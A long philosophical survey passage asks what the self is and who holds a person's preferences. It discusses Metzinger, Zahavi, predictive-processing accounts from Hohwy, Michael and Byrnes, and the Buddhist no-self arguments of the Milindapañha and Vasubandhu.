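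Metzinger helped to design an experiment to test whether the same could happen with a whole body. Volunteers wore a headset showing a three-dimensional film of their own back, as if from two metres behind. For one minute an experimenter stroked their real back, and they saw the strokes on the filmed back either at the same moment or after a delay. In other conditions the headset showed the back of a mannequin or a plain object. The experimenters then moved the blindfolded volunteers and asked them to walk back to where they had been standing. When volunteers had seen their own back or the mannequin's stroked in time with the strokes they felt, they often felt that the figure was their body, and they stopped closer to where it had appeared. This shift was significantly smaller when the strokes were delayed or the headset showed an object.

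Metzinger acknowledges that this was not a full out-of-body experience, because the volunteers did not feel that they had left their bodies and their point of view stayed where it was. In a spontaneous case, the Swiss biochemist Ernst Waelti woke unable to move, tried to roll over, and felt himself fall to the floor without a thud while his body stayed in bed. About 10% of people report an out-of-body experience at some time. Metzinger suspects that the idea of a soul began with accurate reports of these experiences, which would explain why people believe in souls without showing that souls exist.

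Some psychologists, including Peter Lush, doubt that the rubber-hand illusion depends only on how the brain combines sight and touch. Volunteers can often guess what the experimenter expects, and people who respond strongly to hypnotic suggestion tend to report a stronger illusion. Expectation might also affect where people point. Henrik Ehrsson and others have replied that suggestible people also give higher ratings when the stroking is delayed, so suggestibility explains little of the difference between synchronous and delayed stroking, the usual measure of the effect. The objection threatens Metzinger more if volunteers only say what they think the experimenter wants to hear, because the illusion is then no evidence about experience. If suggestion really makes a rubber hand feel like one's own, the brain has still put a rubber hand into its self-model.

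The illusions show that the sense of ownership varies with what the brain integrates, and that it can be wrong. Even taken at face value, they do not show that there are no selves. Somebody feels that the rubber hand is hers, and she may be a soul who is mistaken about her body.

### Zahavi's smaller self

In *The Experiential Self*, the Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi (2011) argues that sceptics of this kind define the self so grandly that it is easy to deny. Developmental psychologists who write about the self rarely mean something that stays the same from birth to death, unaffected by language, relationships or misfortune. A sceptic who has ruled out such a self should claim only that one special kind of self does not exist. Zahavi made this point against Miri Albahari and Georges Dreyfus, two philosophers influenced by Buddhism, but it applies equally to Metzinger's denial of a self that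 is a substance, essence or individual.

Metzinger's answer is that experience itself presents the self as independent and indivisible, with a core, so his target is how things seem to everyone, not a theory that a few philosophers once held. Zahavi doubts that people ordinarily understand themselves in anything like this way.

Zahavi also gives a positive account of the self. Suppose you see a green apple, then see a yellow lemon, then remember the lemon. Both the object and the type of experience have changed, but the first and last experiences still differ less from each other than yours do from a stranger's, because both are present to you in a way that they are present to nobody else. Zahavi identifies the self with this first-personal presence, not with an owner standing behind experiences or with their sum. Metzinger and Dennett hold that the self is fictitious because a fundamental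 account of reality can do without it. Zahavi finds this view "far too austere", since such an account can also do without chairs, operas and marriage ceremonies. He also argues that if there is no self, there can hardly be a "you" or a "we". Zahavi (2024) has since put this challenge to the Buddhist scholar Jay Garfield and the neuroscientist Anil Seth in *Being You — Or Not*.

The comparison with chairs is effective against Metzinger's claim that selves are not among the irreducible constituents of reality, since few things anyone cares about are. It is less effective against his claim that science and philosophy can drop the concept of a self. But Metzinger himself constantly uses the concept of a phenomenal self, and Zahavi would say that he himself never meant anything more by "self". Feeling pain is enough for the pain to be real. If selfhood is likewise a feature of experience, then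 having the experience is enough for there to be a self, and the remaining disagreement is about how to use the word.

The dispute is more than verbal if some experiences lack the feature. Zahavi and Kriegel argue in *For-Me-Ness* that none do. Whatever an experience is like, they say, it is like that for someone, and this "for-me-ness" is part of how the experience feels. They do not think it is a separate sensation alongside the taste of lemon, so Hume could have had it in every perception and still failed to find it. Metzinger had cited the inserted thoughts of schizophrenia as conscious thoughts without mineness. One example of an inserted thought is "Kill God", which a patient attributed to Chris. Zahavi and Kriegel reply that the patient complains because the thought is in her mind and not in someone else's. She may have lost the sense of producing or endorsing it, or gained a feeling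 of alienation from it, but she still experiences it as occurring to her.

Zahavi and Kriegel treat a stranger case in the same way. A patient known as DP could see normally but did not immediately recognise that he was the one seeing and had to work it out. They answer that DP's experience was still available to him in a way it was to nobody else. That is true, but it seems to show only that the experience occurred in DP, and they had promised to show that he felt it as his.

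### Whether experience can occur without a self

Letheby (2020), in *Being for no-one*, uses this weakness. His examples are the fast-acting psychedelics DMT and 5-MeO-DMT, which can produce ego dissolution, in which people report that their sense of self has gone. Kriegel and Alexandre Billon had already considered depersonalisation disorder, whose sufferers feel that they are unreal. They allowed that some of these patients' mental states might lack for-me-ness, but suggested that such states might not be conscious either, since patients describe themselves as zombies and say that nothing registers with them. Letheby argues that the drug reports give the same grounds for thinking the self is absent, without giving those grounds for doubting that the person is conscious.

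Letheby then offers defenders of for-me-ness a choice. If it is something people feel, reports of its absence count against the claim that it is universal, and a defender who rejects every such report makes the claim unfalsifiable. If it isn't something people feel, it is only the fact that experiences occur in somebody, which is not what its defenders meant. Zahavi and Kriegel wrote before Letheby, but what they said about DP would extend to his cases, since the drug-taker can report the experience and the friend sitting beside her cannot. By itself, this argument leaves them with the second option. They can still fall back on their claim that nobody can describe consciousness correctly without mentioning for-me-ness, though people who say they have had selfless experiences dispute this.

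Metzinger's views support Letheby's less straightforwardly than one might expect. In *Splendor and misery of self-models* (Metzinger, Limanowski and Millière, 2018), an interview, he says that full ego dissolution plausibly occurs in severe depersonalisation and in some brain diseases. But he sees a contradiction in reporting it, because it is unclear how someone could remember an experience they were absent from, or know how long a timeless one lasted. He suspects that people forget the complete cases and report the incomplete ones. His interviewers suggest that the brain may instead store an experience without a self and add the "I" when it retrieves the memory. The report would then be right about what the experience was like, but wrong to include a self in it.

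The same problem affects his later work on minimal phenomenal experience, the bare awareness, without thoughts or a sense of self, that some experienced meditators describe. One meditator said that such a state "had no address". Metzinger wonders whether meditators would describe these states as "emptiness" if Buddhist philosophers had not been using the word for twenty-five centuries. Looking more carefully doesn't help, because a meditator who turns her attention inward to see whether a self is there creates an effortful, attending self by doing so. Metzinger compares the minimal self to the light in a refrigerator, which is on whenever anyone opens the door to check. This is as much a problem for Zahavi, who thinks the minimal self is always present, as for anyone who claims to have observed its absence. Selfless experience probably does occur, given how many different conditions seem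 to produce something close to it, but the evidence consists of memories that nobody can check.

### Who has the goals

Metzinger discusses goals mainly as things an organism represents itself as pursuing. He and Vittorio Gallese argued that the brain's motor system interprets the world partly in terms of goals, actions and "intending selves", and assigns them a single causal role. So the "I" in "I want to leave" is part of the brain's model of what is going on. He says there is no agent among the processes that produce this model.

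The organism is still the natural holder of its goals, because Metzinger says that it uses its self-model to control its body as a whole and so to become autonomous. Dennett treats the self as an abstract object, whereas Metzinger's self-model is a process in the brain that helps to steer behaviour, so if it changes, what the organism does may change with it. Whether people want different things after losing their sense of self for a time is a separate, empirical question.

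However, the conscious self-model cannot be the holder of Ruth's preference, because it shuts down when she falls into dreamless sleep, and she still wants to leave the firm then. Zahavi's experiential self has the same problem, since he accepts that it does not exist while she is unconscious. But he thinks an adequate account must also include the self that makes plans and promises and is shaped by its values, which is much closer to the Ruth who wrote the letter.

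Metzinger thinks the self-model matters to whether failing to get what one wants is bad for anyone. He lists four necessary conditions for suffering: consciousness, a conscious self-model, the ability to represent something as bad, and transparency, which makes the organism identify with the bad state instead of merely registering it. He has therefore called for the European Union to ban research that risks creating artificial consciousness, though he admits that nobody knows whether the four conditions are sufficient. If they are necessary, a system could have goals and fail at them without suffering. The robot that lost part of its leg could no longer walk as before and changed its gait, but on Metzinger's account it had no conscious self-model through which the loss could have hurt.

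## Predictive processing: the self as an inferred cause of one's own behaviour

The robot learned to limp by checking predictions about its body against its sensor readings. According to predictive processing, an influential theory of the brain, people constantly do much the same for everything that affects their senses. Hohwy and Michael use this theory to argue that Ruth has a self, which her brain infers just as it infers the weather and the furniture. Other writers accept most of the theory but conclude that her brain made the self up.

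### Weighing a prediction against a signal

Suppose Ruth's phone rings in a dark room. She remembers leaving it 100 centimetres along a shelf, but the ringing seems to come from 130 centimetres along. The 30-centimetre gap is the prediction error. Her best guess combines memory and sound, so it lies between the two positions, closer to the one from the more reliable source. The theory calls a source's reliability its precision, defined as one divided by the variance, which is the average squared size of the source's errors.

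Suppose her memory is typically out by 10 centimetres and her hearing by 20. The variances are 100 and 400, so the precisions are 0.01 and 0.0025. Hearing has a fifth of the total precision (0.0025 out of 0.0125), so she should move her guess a fifth of the way towards the sound, to 106 centimetres. If the room were quieter and her hearing were typically out by only 5 centimetres, its precision would be 0.04, its share would be four-fifths, and her best guess would be 124 centimetres.

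A brain could reach the same answer without knowing any probability theory, by settling on the guess that leaves the least error. The error is the sum of the guess's squared distances from the sources, each multiplied by that source's precision. With the original figures, a guess of 100 gives an error of 2.25, a guess of 130 gives 9, and a guess of 106 gives the minimum, 1.8. For Hohwy and Michael, this is the central idea of the theory. A system that keeps its average prediction error as low as possible in the long run will approximate ideal statistical inference, provided that the errors follow a bell curve.

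The theory arranges many such estimates in levels. Lower levels track things that change quickly, such as the position of a light, and higher levels track slower regularities that help to predict them. Each level sends predictions down. According to *Minimal self-models and the free energy principle* (Limanowski and Blankenburg, 2013), only the error travels up, meaning the part of the signal that the predictions failed to account for.

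### From a blink to a character

If a light keeps vanishing for an instant, someone may be waving a hand in front of it, or the person watching may be blinking. If blinking explains the pattern better, the brain adopts that explanation and so represents part of its own body, without any special faculty for self-knowledge. Unlike a system that never moved, one that acts must include itself in its model of the world, because its movements keep changing what it senses. According to *Consciousness in active inference*, people likewise feel that they are acting when they infer that they are the cause of what they sense.

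Some causes of a person's movements are internal, such as fear. People blink at a puff of air, and also at a sudden noise that frightens them. To predict which blinks will come with a racing heart and an attempt to flee, the brain has to represent fear. Over the years it builds a model of many such hidden, connected causes, including character traits, standing beliefs, desires and intentions. Hohwy and Michael identify the self with these causes. They add that the brain's model of the causes helps to guide behaviour and so becomes one of the causes itself.

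The causes operate over different timescales. Reaching for a cup takes a second or two, a shopping trip a few hours and revising for an exam several days, while a trait such as fastidiousness may last a lifetime. At the top of the model, where no detail remains, Hohwy and Michael place the belief that one exists and acts, though they present this part as speculative.

Hohwy and Michael think that Hume looked in the right place but at the wrong timescale. They compare him to someone who sees snow, blossom and falling leaves and complains of never seeing a season. They call this the short-timescale fallacy. But Hume already held that perceptions cause one another, so he could reply that a slow pattern among them is just a more interesting fact about the bundle. Hohwy and Michael say that the self they describe is more than a bundle because its levels constantly correct one another. That makes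 the self better organised than Hume suggested, but it does not add an owner of the perceptions.

Venter (2018), in *Representing the Self in Predictive Processing*, objects to treating oneself as one more object to infer. Ruth can be wrong about who is reaching for a mug when she sees a woman in a mirror, but not when she feels her own arm reaching, because only her own body supplies that feeling. Venter concludes that Ruth does not infer the self that does the feeling. But her certainty may come from how the body is wired. If the brain receives internal signals from only one body, it can attribute them by inference and still never pick the wrong person. In any case, Ruth can be certain that she is reaching without being certain why, and the Hohwy–Michael theory is mainly about why people act as they do.

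### Too little detail and too much

A model of oneself can go wrong in two opposite ways. Hohwy and Michael illustrate this with a man who loves ice cream but worries about his weight. He wants ice cream every day. The worry is a slower cause that shows mostly after New Year, when he manages to go without ice cream for a couple of months.

Suppose he eats ice cream on 90% of days from March to December and on 20% of days in January and February, which averages 79% over the year. If he thinks of himself as someone who eats ice cream on 79% of days, his model underfits, and he will expect too little in summer and far too much in January. He could also memorise this year's calendar, including the hot July day when he happened to go without, and expect next year to repeat it day by day. That model overfits, because he has mistaken accidents for facts about himself.

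Each model's score is the average squared gap between its forecast and what the man does each day over the following year, counting 1 if he eats ice cream and 0 if he doesn't. Lower scores are better. If his lapses within each season are random, the expected score is about 0.17 for the flat 79% model, 0.20 for the memorised calendar, and 0.10 for a model with one rate for winter and another for the rest of the year. So the man should keep his New Year resolution in his model of himself and leave out the day in July.

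Ruth has the same problem. "I have been careful for long enough" may describe a slow change in what she wants, or she may have fitted it to one bad month. Neither she nor a friend who heard her say it could tell which without more months to go on. Hohwy and Michael also expect people's self-models to differ in depth. A shallow model captures few long-term regularities, and Strawson may partly be describing such a model when he says that he has no sense of a continuing self.

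### Learning to be predictable

A brain can sometimes make a prediction come true instead of revising it. If you expect to hear the radio from beside your chair, you can move it there. This is active inference, and it lets a self-model influence the behaviour it describes. Hohwy and Michael imagine someone who keeps pulling sources of classical music closer, learns from this that she loves it, and moves to Vienna, where she will hear more.

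They argue that even a model that can make itself true is constrained by evidence. Their example is someone who does not consider himself a fan of atonal music but keeps attending Schönberg concerts. He could preserve his opinion of himself by moving to Wyoming, where he supposes there are no such concerts. But to choose Wyoming for that reason, he must already have worked out that he goes to hear Schönberg whenever he can. The example is convincing, but it depends on his having a settled taste to discover. Several futures might fit Ruth equally well, and then the evidence she creates by acting may confirm whichever account of herself she started with.

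Hohwy and Michael's larger claim is that people acquire in childhood much of the self that they later infer. By about eighteen months, a child who watches an adult try and fail to close a drawer tends to close it rather than copy the failure. The child has apparently modelled the adult as someone with a goal. Younger babies avoid an object after seeing a caregiver look at it with fear or disgust. Children learn words in a similar way. If an adult says she will find the "toma", scowls at several objects and smiles at one, the child applies the word to the one she smiled at. In each case the child uses a model of what agents are like to understand an adult, and then acts as the model predicts an agent would. This makes the child more like the model, and so easier to predict for other people who use it.

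Adults' expectations also affect how a child turns out. For example, adults more often hear a boy's cry as anger than as sadness. The philosopher Matteo Mameli called this kind of influence mindshaping, and it continues into adulthood. People who hear themselves described as generous may try to live up to it. In one experiment on a woman whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated, the experimenters told her right hemisphere to leave the room and then asked her left hemisphere what she was doing. She said she was going to get a soda, and then she got one.

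This feedback loop gives Dennett an explanation he needed, that treating people as rational agents works so well because they grew up trying to fit that description. The findings about imitation and word learning support the loop fairly directly. Hohwy and Michael also cite experiments in which infants appear to understand that other people have false beliefs, but attempts to repeat some experiments of that kind have failed. The loop doesn't depend on them, since it requires only that young children have rough expectations about agents.

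The loop would stabilise whatever model of a person a community shared, so it need not produce unified selves. Where everyone expects spirits to take people over from time to time, it should produce people who fit that expectation.

### Being wrong about oneself

Hohwy and Michael agree with Dennett that experiences have no immaterial owner, and their self-model is a kind of narrative in the loose sense that it places single events within longer patterns. But they make three objections to theories that treat the self literally as a life story. First, stories need language, so babies and animals would have no selves, and it is hard to see how a narrative self could develop from whatever they do have. Second, stories are coherent, while many people experience their lives as more like a collection of fragments. Their most serious objection is that if people were the authors of their selves in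 the way that Conan Doyle was the author of Holmes, it would be hard to explain how they can be mistaken about themselves, for example in thinking that they are kind or that people love them.

If the self consists of real causes, it is easy to explain how people can be wrong about themselves. The man who thinks he is kind has a poor model of what makes him act, and his colleagues can dispute it because they have seen much of the same evidence. Ruth may likewise be wrong that bad management is driving her out. Her desires are among the causes that make up her self, so on this theory her preference is literally part of her self.

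Sebo raised a similar problem about Tim, who thinks he is a loving brother. It counts against any theory on which a person's story about himself determines the facts about him. It counts less against Velleman, whose narrator can say he is going to the library and fail to get there. Hohwy and Michael's own theory also makes the line between accurate and mistaken descriptions a little less clear. Someone whose friends wrongly call her generous may become generous because of the label, making the description accurate.

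It is also unclear what kind of thing they take the self to be. They say that it "is identical to these causes", but later describe it as an abstraction that is useful for recognising long-term patterns. If one mechanism makes Ruth keep both her ledgers and her kitchen tidy, then her fastidiousness is a cause, but if a separate habit produces each, "fastidious" is only a summary of her behaviour. Predicting her behaviour well isn't enough to show which is true.

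Predicting Ruth's choices successfully would not show that her preferences are unified either. Hohwy and Michael require the model to be coherent, but only in the sense that its levels predict one another well. Suppose Ruth reliably prefers the first box of ornaments to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. An excellent self-model would predict each of her choices, but she would still have no consistent ranking.

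### A model of something that isn't there

Letheby and Gerrans, in a symposium on their paper *Self unbound* (2017), accept that the brain has a many-layered predictive model of a self and that the model affects thought and behaviour, but they deny that it describes anything real. The brain makes sense of a table by positing one thing that is brown, hard and flat-topped. They think that it does the same with its own experiences, positing a single, indivisible thing that has them all and stays the same throughout. They hold that no such thing exists, so the model is false, however useful. They compare it with people's ideas of gods, which have enormous effects on what believers do, although those effects don't make the ideas into gods.

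The dispute with Hohwy and Michael depends on how much of a description can be wrong before it stops describing anything. People who thought whales were fish were still talking about whales, but people who thought Zeus threw thunderbolts were not talking about electrical discharge. In the same symposium, Michael argues that the self-model is more like the belief about whales. It refers to the inner causes it has been interacting with since childhood, even if it wrongly represents them as one indivisible thing. Letheby and Gerrans consider the mismatch too great, but they concede that settling the matter would take a theory of reference and that what remains without the false part might deserve the name "self".

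Their case depends on their claim about what the model represents, which is open to doubt. Michael asks why it should represent an indivisible thing and not a patterned bundle. Jie Sui and Glyn Humphreys found that people process information about themselves faster, even when it is only an arbitrary shape paired with the word "you". But shapes paired with friends also get some of this advantage, so the boundary of the self looks gradual. Letheby and Gerrans reply that a model of a table includes its position and sentimental value as well as its shape, and that a model of one sharply bounded self can likewise include its friends. Raphaël Millière, another contributor, points out that belief in a lasting self distinct from the body varies between cultures. Letheby and Gerrans answer that the brain may represent such a self at a level deeper than belief. That may be so, but then the most obvious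 kind of evidence, what people say they are, cannot test the claim.

Ruth's wish to leave is still real on this account. Letheby and Gerrans describe the brain as constantly tracking what matters to the organism's goals, which implies that the goals belong to the organism. The self-model attributes them to an imaginary bearer, and that attribution then affects what the organism attends to. On this view, when Ruth thinks "I want to leave", she is right that the desire exists but mistaken that it belongs to the self she means by "I".

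### The pillow and the person in bed

In *The Active Self*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2024) starts from the same kind of predictive learning as Hohwy and Michael but separates the self from motivation more sharply. A brain soon learns to predict a rock, and it stops attending to television static, which it can't predict. A live mouse holds its attention and keeps surprising it. Byrnes thinks the brain deals with the mouse by treating surprisingness as a property of the mouse, as if nothing further caused the animal's actions. When surprising movements keep leading to the same result, the brain adds the idea of wanting. Someone watching a woman at breakfast can't predict exactly how her arm will move, but can predict that she will drink the coffee.

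A small child learns these ideas from people and animals and then applies them to her own mind. She can't foresee the plans that come into her head, but they tend towards foreseeable ends. So her brain infers something inside her that does the wanting, which Byrnes calls the Active Self. He thinks nothing real corresponds to it, because it is defined as an uncaused origin of decisions, and every decision has causes in the brain.

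In a later essay, *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes explains motivation without it. Every thought has a valence, which means roughly that it attracts or repels. Attractive thoughts stay in mind and prompt plans to make them real, while repellent ones drop out. Someone lying in bed may want to get up but be unable to bring herself to. The thought of herself getting up is attractive, and so is the softness of the pillow. Both attractions come from the same brain, but because one thought is about her and the other is about a pillow, she calls the first her desire and the second an urge that gets in its way. On Byrnes's account, the self-model determines which motives she counts as hers, but it poorly predicts which one she will act on.

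If Byrnes is right, Ruth's preference is a pattern in what attracts her. Thoughts of herself handing in the letter attract her, but so do thoughts that pull the other way, such as the comfort of a familiar desk. These patterns come from innate drives and what she has learned. He doesn't say that anything has to hold them, though the obvious candidate is the organism whose brain produces them. They may not form a single ranking, since a brain can plan towards two incompatible goals by switching between them.

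Byrnes allows the self-model some influence, through association. The idea of driving to the beach is attractive until it calls up the idea of sitting in traffic, and ideas about oneself can have the same effect. His examples suggest that the influence is considerable. A smoker who is trying to quit may fetch a cigarette from the bottom of a bag on impulse. But if the plan is elaborate enough to make him think about his own mind, he also thinks of himself as someone who smokes, which repels him, and he may drop the plan. Willpower works similarly on this account. The woman in bed keeps her attention on the thought of herself getting up. The same strategy would not work for staying in bed, because staying in bed stops being attractive once she pictures herself doing it. So how someone regards herself can determine which of her motives she plans carefully for.

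Byrnes disagrees with Hohwy and Michael less than their conclusions suggest. Byrnes defines the Active Self as uncaused, whereas Hohwy and Michael describe the self as a set of ordinary causes that have causes of their own, such as the adults who raised the person. Byrnes also accepts that many other parts of people's idea of themselves are accurate. His argument challenges the idea of the self as an uncaused author of decisions, but does little to challenge the idea of the self as a set of lasting traits and desires.

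### Wanting and expecting

The predictive framework has a distinctive account of desire, which Byrnes's framework does not need. According to active inference, when Ruth reaches for the drawer where she keeps her letter, her brain predicts the feeling of a hand already on the handle. Her arm is at rest, so the prediction is wrong. Instead of dropping the prediction, her brain gives it more weight than the signals from the resting arm, and her muscles move the arm until the signals match the prediction. Hohwy writes in *Conscious self-evidencing*, "It is as if the system believes it is already executing the action". For larger decisions, the system compares possible courses of action, called policies. It favours those whose results are least ambiguous and come closest to what Hohwy calls its "expected (or desired) state".

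Many readers will object to treating wants as predictions, because people often want one thing and expect another. Ruth may long to leave while being nearly certain that in ten years she will still be there. If she expected rain and the day is dry, she was wrong and should change her mind, but if she only wanted rain, she made no mistake. A theory that has only predictions seems unable to explain why a brain should correct some of them and act to fulfil others. Saying that it fulfils the ones it is surest of doesn't help, since being sure of something is not the same as wanting it. And if the brain's whole aim is to avoid surprise, the ideal life would be one spent in a dark, silent room.

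Defenders can reply that the mathematics uses two sets of probabilities. The first gives the forecast probability of each outcome under each policy. The second gives how often the system "expects" each outcome simply because of the kind of system it is, and these probabilities function as its desires. The theory scores a policy partly by how far the two sets diverge. This divergence is the sum over outcomes of *q* ln(*q*/*p*), where *q* is an outcome's forecast probability and *p* is its probability in the second set. A smaller divergence counts in the policy's favour.

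Suppose Ruth's second set gives interesting work a probability of 0.9 and dull work 0.1. She forecasts a probability of interesting work of only 0.1 if she stays and 0.6 if she leaves. Staying scores 1.76 and leaving 0.31, so the theory favours leaving. She can be completely confident that her future at the firm would be dull and still "expect" interesting work in the sense that guides her choice.

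The reply also addresses the dark room. A person's second set includes food, company and daylight, so the room would soon be a poor match for it. Hohwy adds that systems can act to find things out as well as to reach the states they want, so a newcomer to a city might explore it before choosing a café, even if exploring has some drawbacks.

The theory keeps the difference between wanting and expecting, but it does so by counting as expectations a set of numbers that nobody uses to forecast anything. These look like preferences written as probabilities. If the divergence were the whole score, a job certain to be interesting would score 0.11, which is worse than the perfect 0 of a job with a 90% chance of being interesting. Nobody who wants interesting work would choose the second job. A modeller can fix this by moving the 0.9 closer to 1, but the need for a fix shows that matching a probability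 is different from wanting an outcome.

Ruth's expectations of herself are a harder case. In this theory an agent predicts its own actions from the same scores that make it act, so if leaving scores best, she should expect to leave. A defender could say that a slow level of her model predicts "I am someone who stays" while a faster level favours going. That may well be true, but unless someone can measure each level's weight independently, the theory could describe her equally well whether she stayed or left.

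If the reply is right, Ruth's preferences belong to the generative model of the whole organism, and only some of them need to appear in her model of herself. For example, she could prefer interesting work without knowing it.

### How much of this anyone has seen in a brain

The most general part of the theory, the free energy principle, derives the minimising of surprise from what it takes for a self-organising system to keep existing. Hohwy calls this reasoning conceptual and mathematical, not an experimental finding, and says that systems may or may not conform to the principle. So evidence has to come from specific models of specific abilities.

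There is some evidence for this account of the bodily self. In the rubber-hand illusion, the felt position of the real hand usually drifts only part of the way towards the rubber hand, by several centimetres. Limanowski and Blankenburg treat this as compelling support, because a brain that weighed sight against the feeling of the arm's position would produce this compromise. But a brain that averaged the two signals in some other way, without any hierarchy of predictions, would produce it too. They also report that the layout of the cortex fits predictive coding surprisingly well, which makes the theory plausible for perception but doesn't test whether it explains character.

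There is much less evidence for extending this account from hands to character. Hohwy and Michael support the extension with everyday examples and studies of children's behaviour, but cite no brain recordings of predictions about what sort of person someone is. Letheby and Gerrans link the self-model to two brain networks and propose a test. They predict that people on psychedelics will lose some of the usual speed advantage for information about themselves, and will lose more of it the more their sense of self fades. Millière doubts that the result would mean much, because the drugs disrupt attention and would probably slow people down on every version of the task. Byrnes proposes that the brain has an innate drive against forcing attention to stay on one thing, which would explain why willpower runs out. He says the signal this drive requires could in principle be measured, but he doesn't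 think anyone has tried.

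## Buddhist arguments that there is no self

Letheby and Gerrans think Ruth is right that there is a wish to leave but mistaken about what has it. Buddhist philosophers in India defended a similar view for more than a thousand years, against opponents who thought desire was some of the best evidence for a self. The dispute mattered in practice because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personhood in Classical Indian Philosophy*, most people on both sides believed that living beings pass through a cycle of rebirth full of suffering. They also believed that ignorance of what we really are keeps us in it. Hindu philosophers mostly hoped to escape by coming to know the self, while Buddhists mostly hoped to escape by seeing that there is no self.

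The philosopher Mark Siderits explains that the Buddhists used *ātman* ("self") to mean the essence of the whole that body and mind make up, and *pudgala* ("person") to mean the whole itself. They all rejected the self, but they disagreed about the person.

### What nobody can control

In *The Five (Brethren)*, a translation of an early discourse, the Buddha speaks to five monks in a deer park near Varanasi. He divides a human being into five aggregates, or kinds of physical and mental event: form (the body), feeling (such as pleasure and pain), perception (recognising and labelling things), fabrications (intentions and mental habits) and consciousness. Ruth's wish to leave would be a fabrication. He argues from the fact that people lack control over the aggregates:

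1. If an aggregate were my self, it would not cause me distress, and I could make it be as I wished.
2. Every aggregate causes me distress, and I cannot make any of them be as I wish.
3. So no aggregate is my self.

He also argues from change:

1. Every aggregate is impermanent.
2. Whatever is impermanent is a source of distress.
3. It is not fitting to regard something impermanent and distressing as my self.
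4. So it is not fitting to regard any aggregate as my self.

The argument from control applies to desires as much as to bodies, since Ruth can't stop wanting to leave just by deciding to. But its opening premise is strong, because a self might have limited powers, just as a king who cannot make it rain is still a king. The argument therefore works only against a self that is supposed to have complete control.

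Ruth can want to change any of her aggregates, including her habits and desires. An opponent might say that nothing can act on itself, so whatever wants to change them must lie outside all five. In *Buddhism as Philosophy* (2007), Siderits answers for the Buddhists that the aggregates could take turns controlling one another. On Monday Ruth's caution overrules her boredom, and on Friday her boredom makes her ashamed of her caution. A shifting coalition of aggregates does what seemed to require a permanent controller. If so, a preference belongs to whichever coalition is in control, and there is no particular reason to expect successive coalitions to rank Ruth's options in the same way.

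Neither argument rules out a self that isn't one of the aggregates. To rule one out, the Buddha would need the further premise that a human being consists only of the aggregates. A note to the translation cites other early discourses that seem to describe a consciousness outside all five. In this discourse, the Buddha draws the practical conclusion that a monk who stops thinking "this is mine" about his body and mind will stop clinging to them and find release.

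### The king's chariot

The most famous Buddhist argument about persons comes from a dialogue between the Bactrian king Milinda and a monk. As translated in Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Similes and Short Parables from the Questions of Milinda*, the monk says that people call him Nāgasena, but that this is a mere name and implies no individual. Milinda objects that there would then be no one to wear the robes or keep the monastic rules, and that killing Nāgasena would not be taking a life. He asks whether Nāgasena is his hair, his nails, his liver, any of the aggregates, all of them together, or something else, and the monk answers no each time.

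Nāgasena then asks how the king travelled there. Milinda says he came in a chariot. Is the chariot its pole, its axle, its wheels, all the parts together, or something apart from them? Milinda has to answer no every time, but he denies that he was lying. People use the word "chariot", he says, because of the pole, the axle, the wheels and so on. Nāgasena tells him that the same is true of "Nāgasena". His argument runs:

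1. A chariot is not any one of its parts, nor all of them together, nor anything apart from them.
2. People still speak correctly when they use the word "chariot" because of the parts.
3. So "chariot" is a useful name and does not stand for some further thing.
4. A person is related to the aggregates as a chariot is related to its parts.
5. So "Nāgasena" is a useful name and does not stand for some further thing.

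Nāgasena's denial that a chariot is all its parts together sounds odd, but it makes sense if the parts are lying in a heap. One could say instead that a chariot is its parts once assembled, and that this is a real thing, much as Zahavi says of chairs. Nāgasena's main point would survive, because there would still be no chariot over and above the assembled parts. Some of the oddity may come from later editing. In *The Opening Debate in the Milindapañha*, Anālayo (2021) compared the Pali text with a Chinese version and found that the Pali debate had grown, and that the additions partly obscured how it was supposed to work. Opponents have more reason to dispute the comparison between persons and chariots, since chariots don't want anything.

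Nāgasena also explains how a person continues over time. When Milinda says that he is a different person from the baby he once was, Nāgasena answers that this would mean Milinda never had a mother, and that a man who loses his hands for a crime is not the man who committed it. He compares a life to a lamp that burns all night. The flame before dawn is not the evening flame, but each moment's flame comes from the one before. On his view, this succession continues into the next life, so people cannot escape the results of what they did in earlier lives.

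To defend this last claim, Nagasena imagines a thief who says he is innocent because the mangoes he took are not the ones the owner planted. Milinda agrees that the thief is guilty, because the later mangoes came from the earlier ones. But the man on trial is the same man who took the mangoes, and only the mangoes have changed. The story shows that an owner's claim to a thing can extend to whatever grows from it. It doesn't explain why guilt should pass to a new person, which is what Milinda had asked.

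### Vasubandhu and the two truths

Vasubandhu, a Buddhist philosopher of the fourth or fifth century, gave a more systematic argument. Das (2023), in *Vasubandhu on the First Person*, reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. The word "self" refers to something, namely whatever "I" picks out, which has experiences, acts and lasts through time.
2. If "self" refers to something, we can know of that thing by perception or by inference.
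3. Neither perception nor inference reveals anything separate from the aggregates that plays this role.
4. A stream of aggregates, in which earlier events cause later ones, can play it.
5. So "self" refers to a stream of aggregates.

Vasubandhu thinks that people who look inward perceive only things like feelings and thoughts, as Hume later reported. He accepts that we can infer things we don't perceive. For example, some people see and others don't, so sight must require something that blind people lack. But he thinks nothing we observe gives us a similar reason to infer a self. Das considers the second premise too strong, since there might be things that nobody can detect, and suggests replacing it with the claim that we have no reason to believe in them. The argument then shows that belief in an inner self is unjustified, not that it is false. Vasubandhu's opponents mostly attack the fourth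 premise, which he leaves unstated.

For Vasubandhu, a stream of aggregates is not a basic ingredient of the world, because a basic ingredient must survive being broken up both physically and in thought. A pot fails the first test, since smashing it leaves no pot. Water passes the first test, since dividing it leaves water, but it fails the second. If you remove its liquidity, its look and its other qualities in thought, there is nothing left to think of as water. Things that fail either test exist conventionally, which means it is useful to accept that they exist. Things that pass both exist ultimately. Vasubandhu thinks only momentary physical and mental events pass both, such as an instance of heat or of pain.

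There are therefore two kinds of truth, conventional and ultimate. The sentence "There is a pot on the table" is only conventionally true, because it mentions something that does not ultimately exist. It still counts as true because it indirectly tracks things that do. Siderits adds that the concept of a pot suits creatures that need to store things and can't keep track of all a pot's parts.

"Ruth wants to leave" can be true in the same way. Vasubandhu compares such sentences to "The forest has borne fruit", which is true if some of the trees have fruit. The sentence about Ruth is true if a desire to leave has arisen in the stream that people call Ruth. Ultimately there are only the desire and the events around it, with no Ruth in addition, just as there is no forest in addition to the trees. A forest can bear apples and pears in the same year, so the comparison gives no reason to think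 that the desires in one stream must fit into a single ranking.

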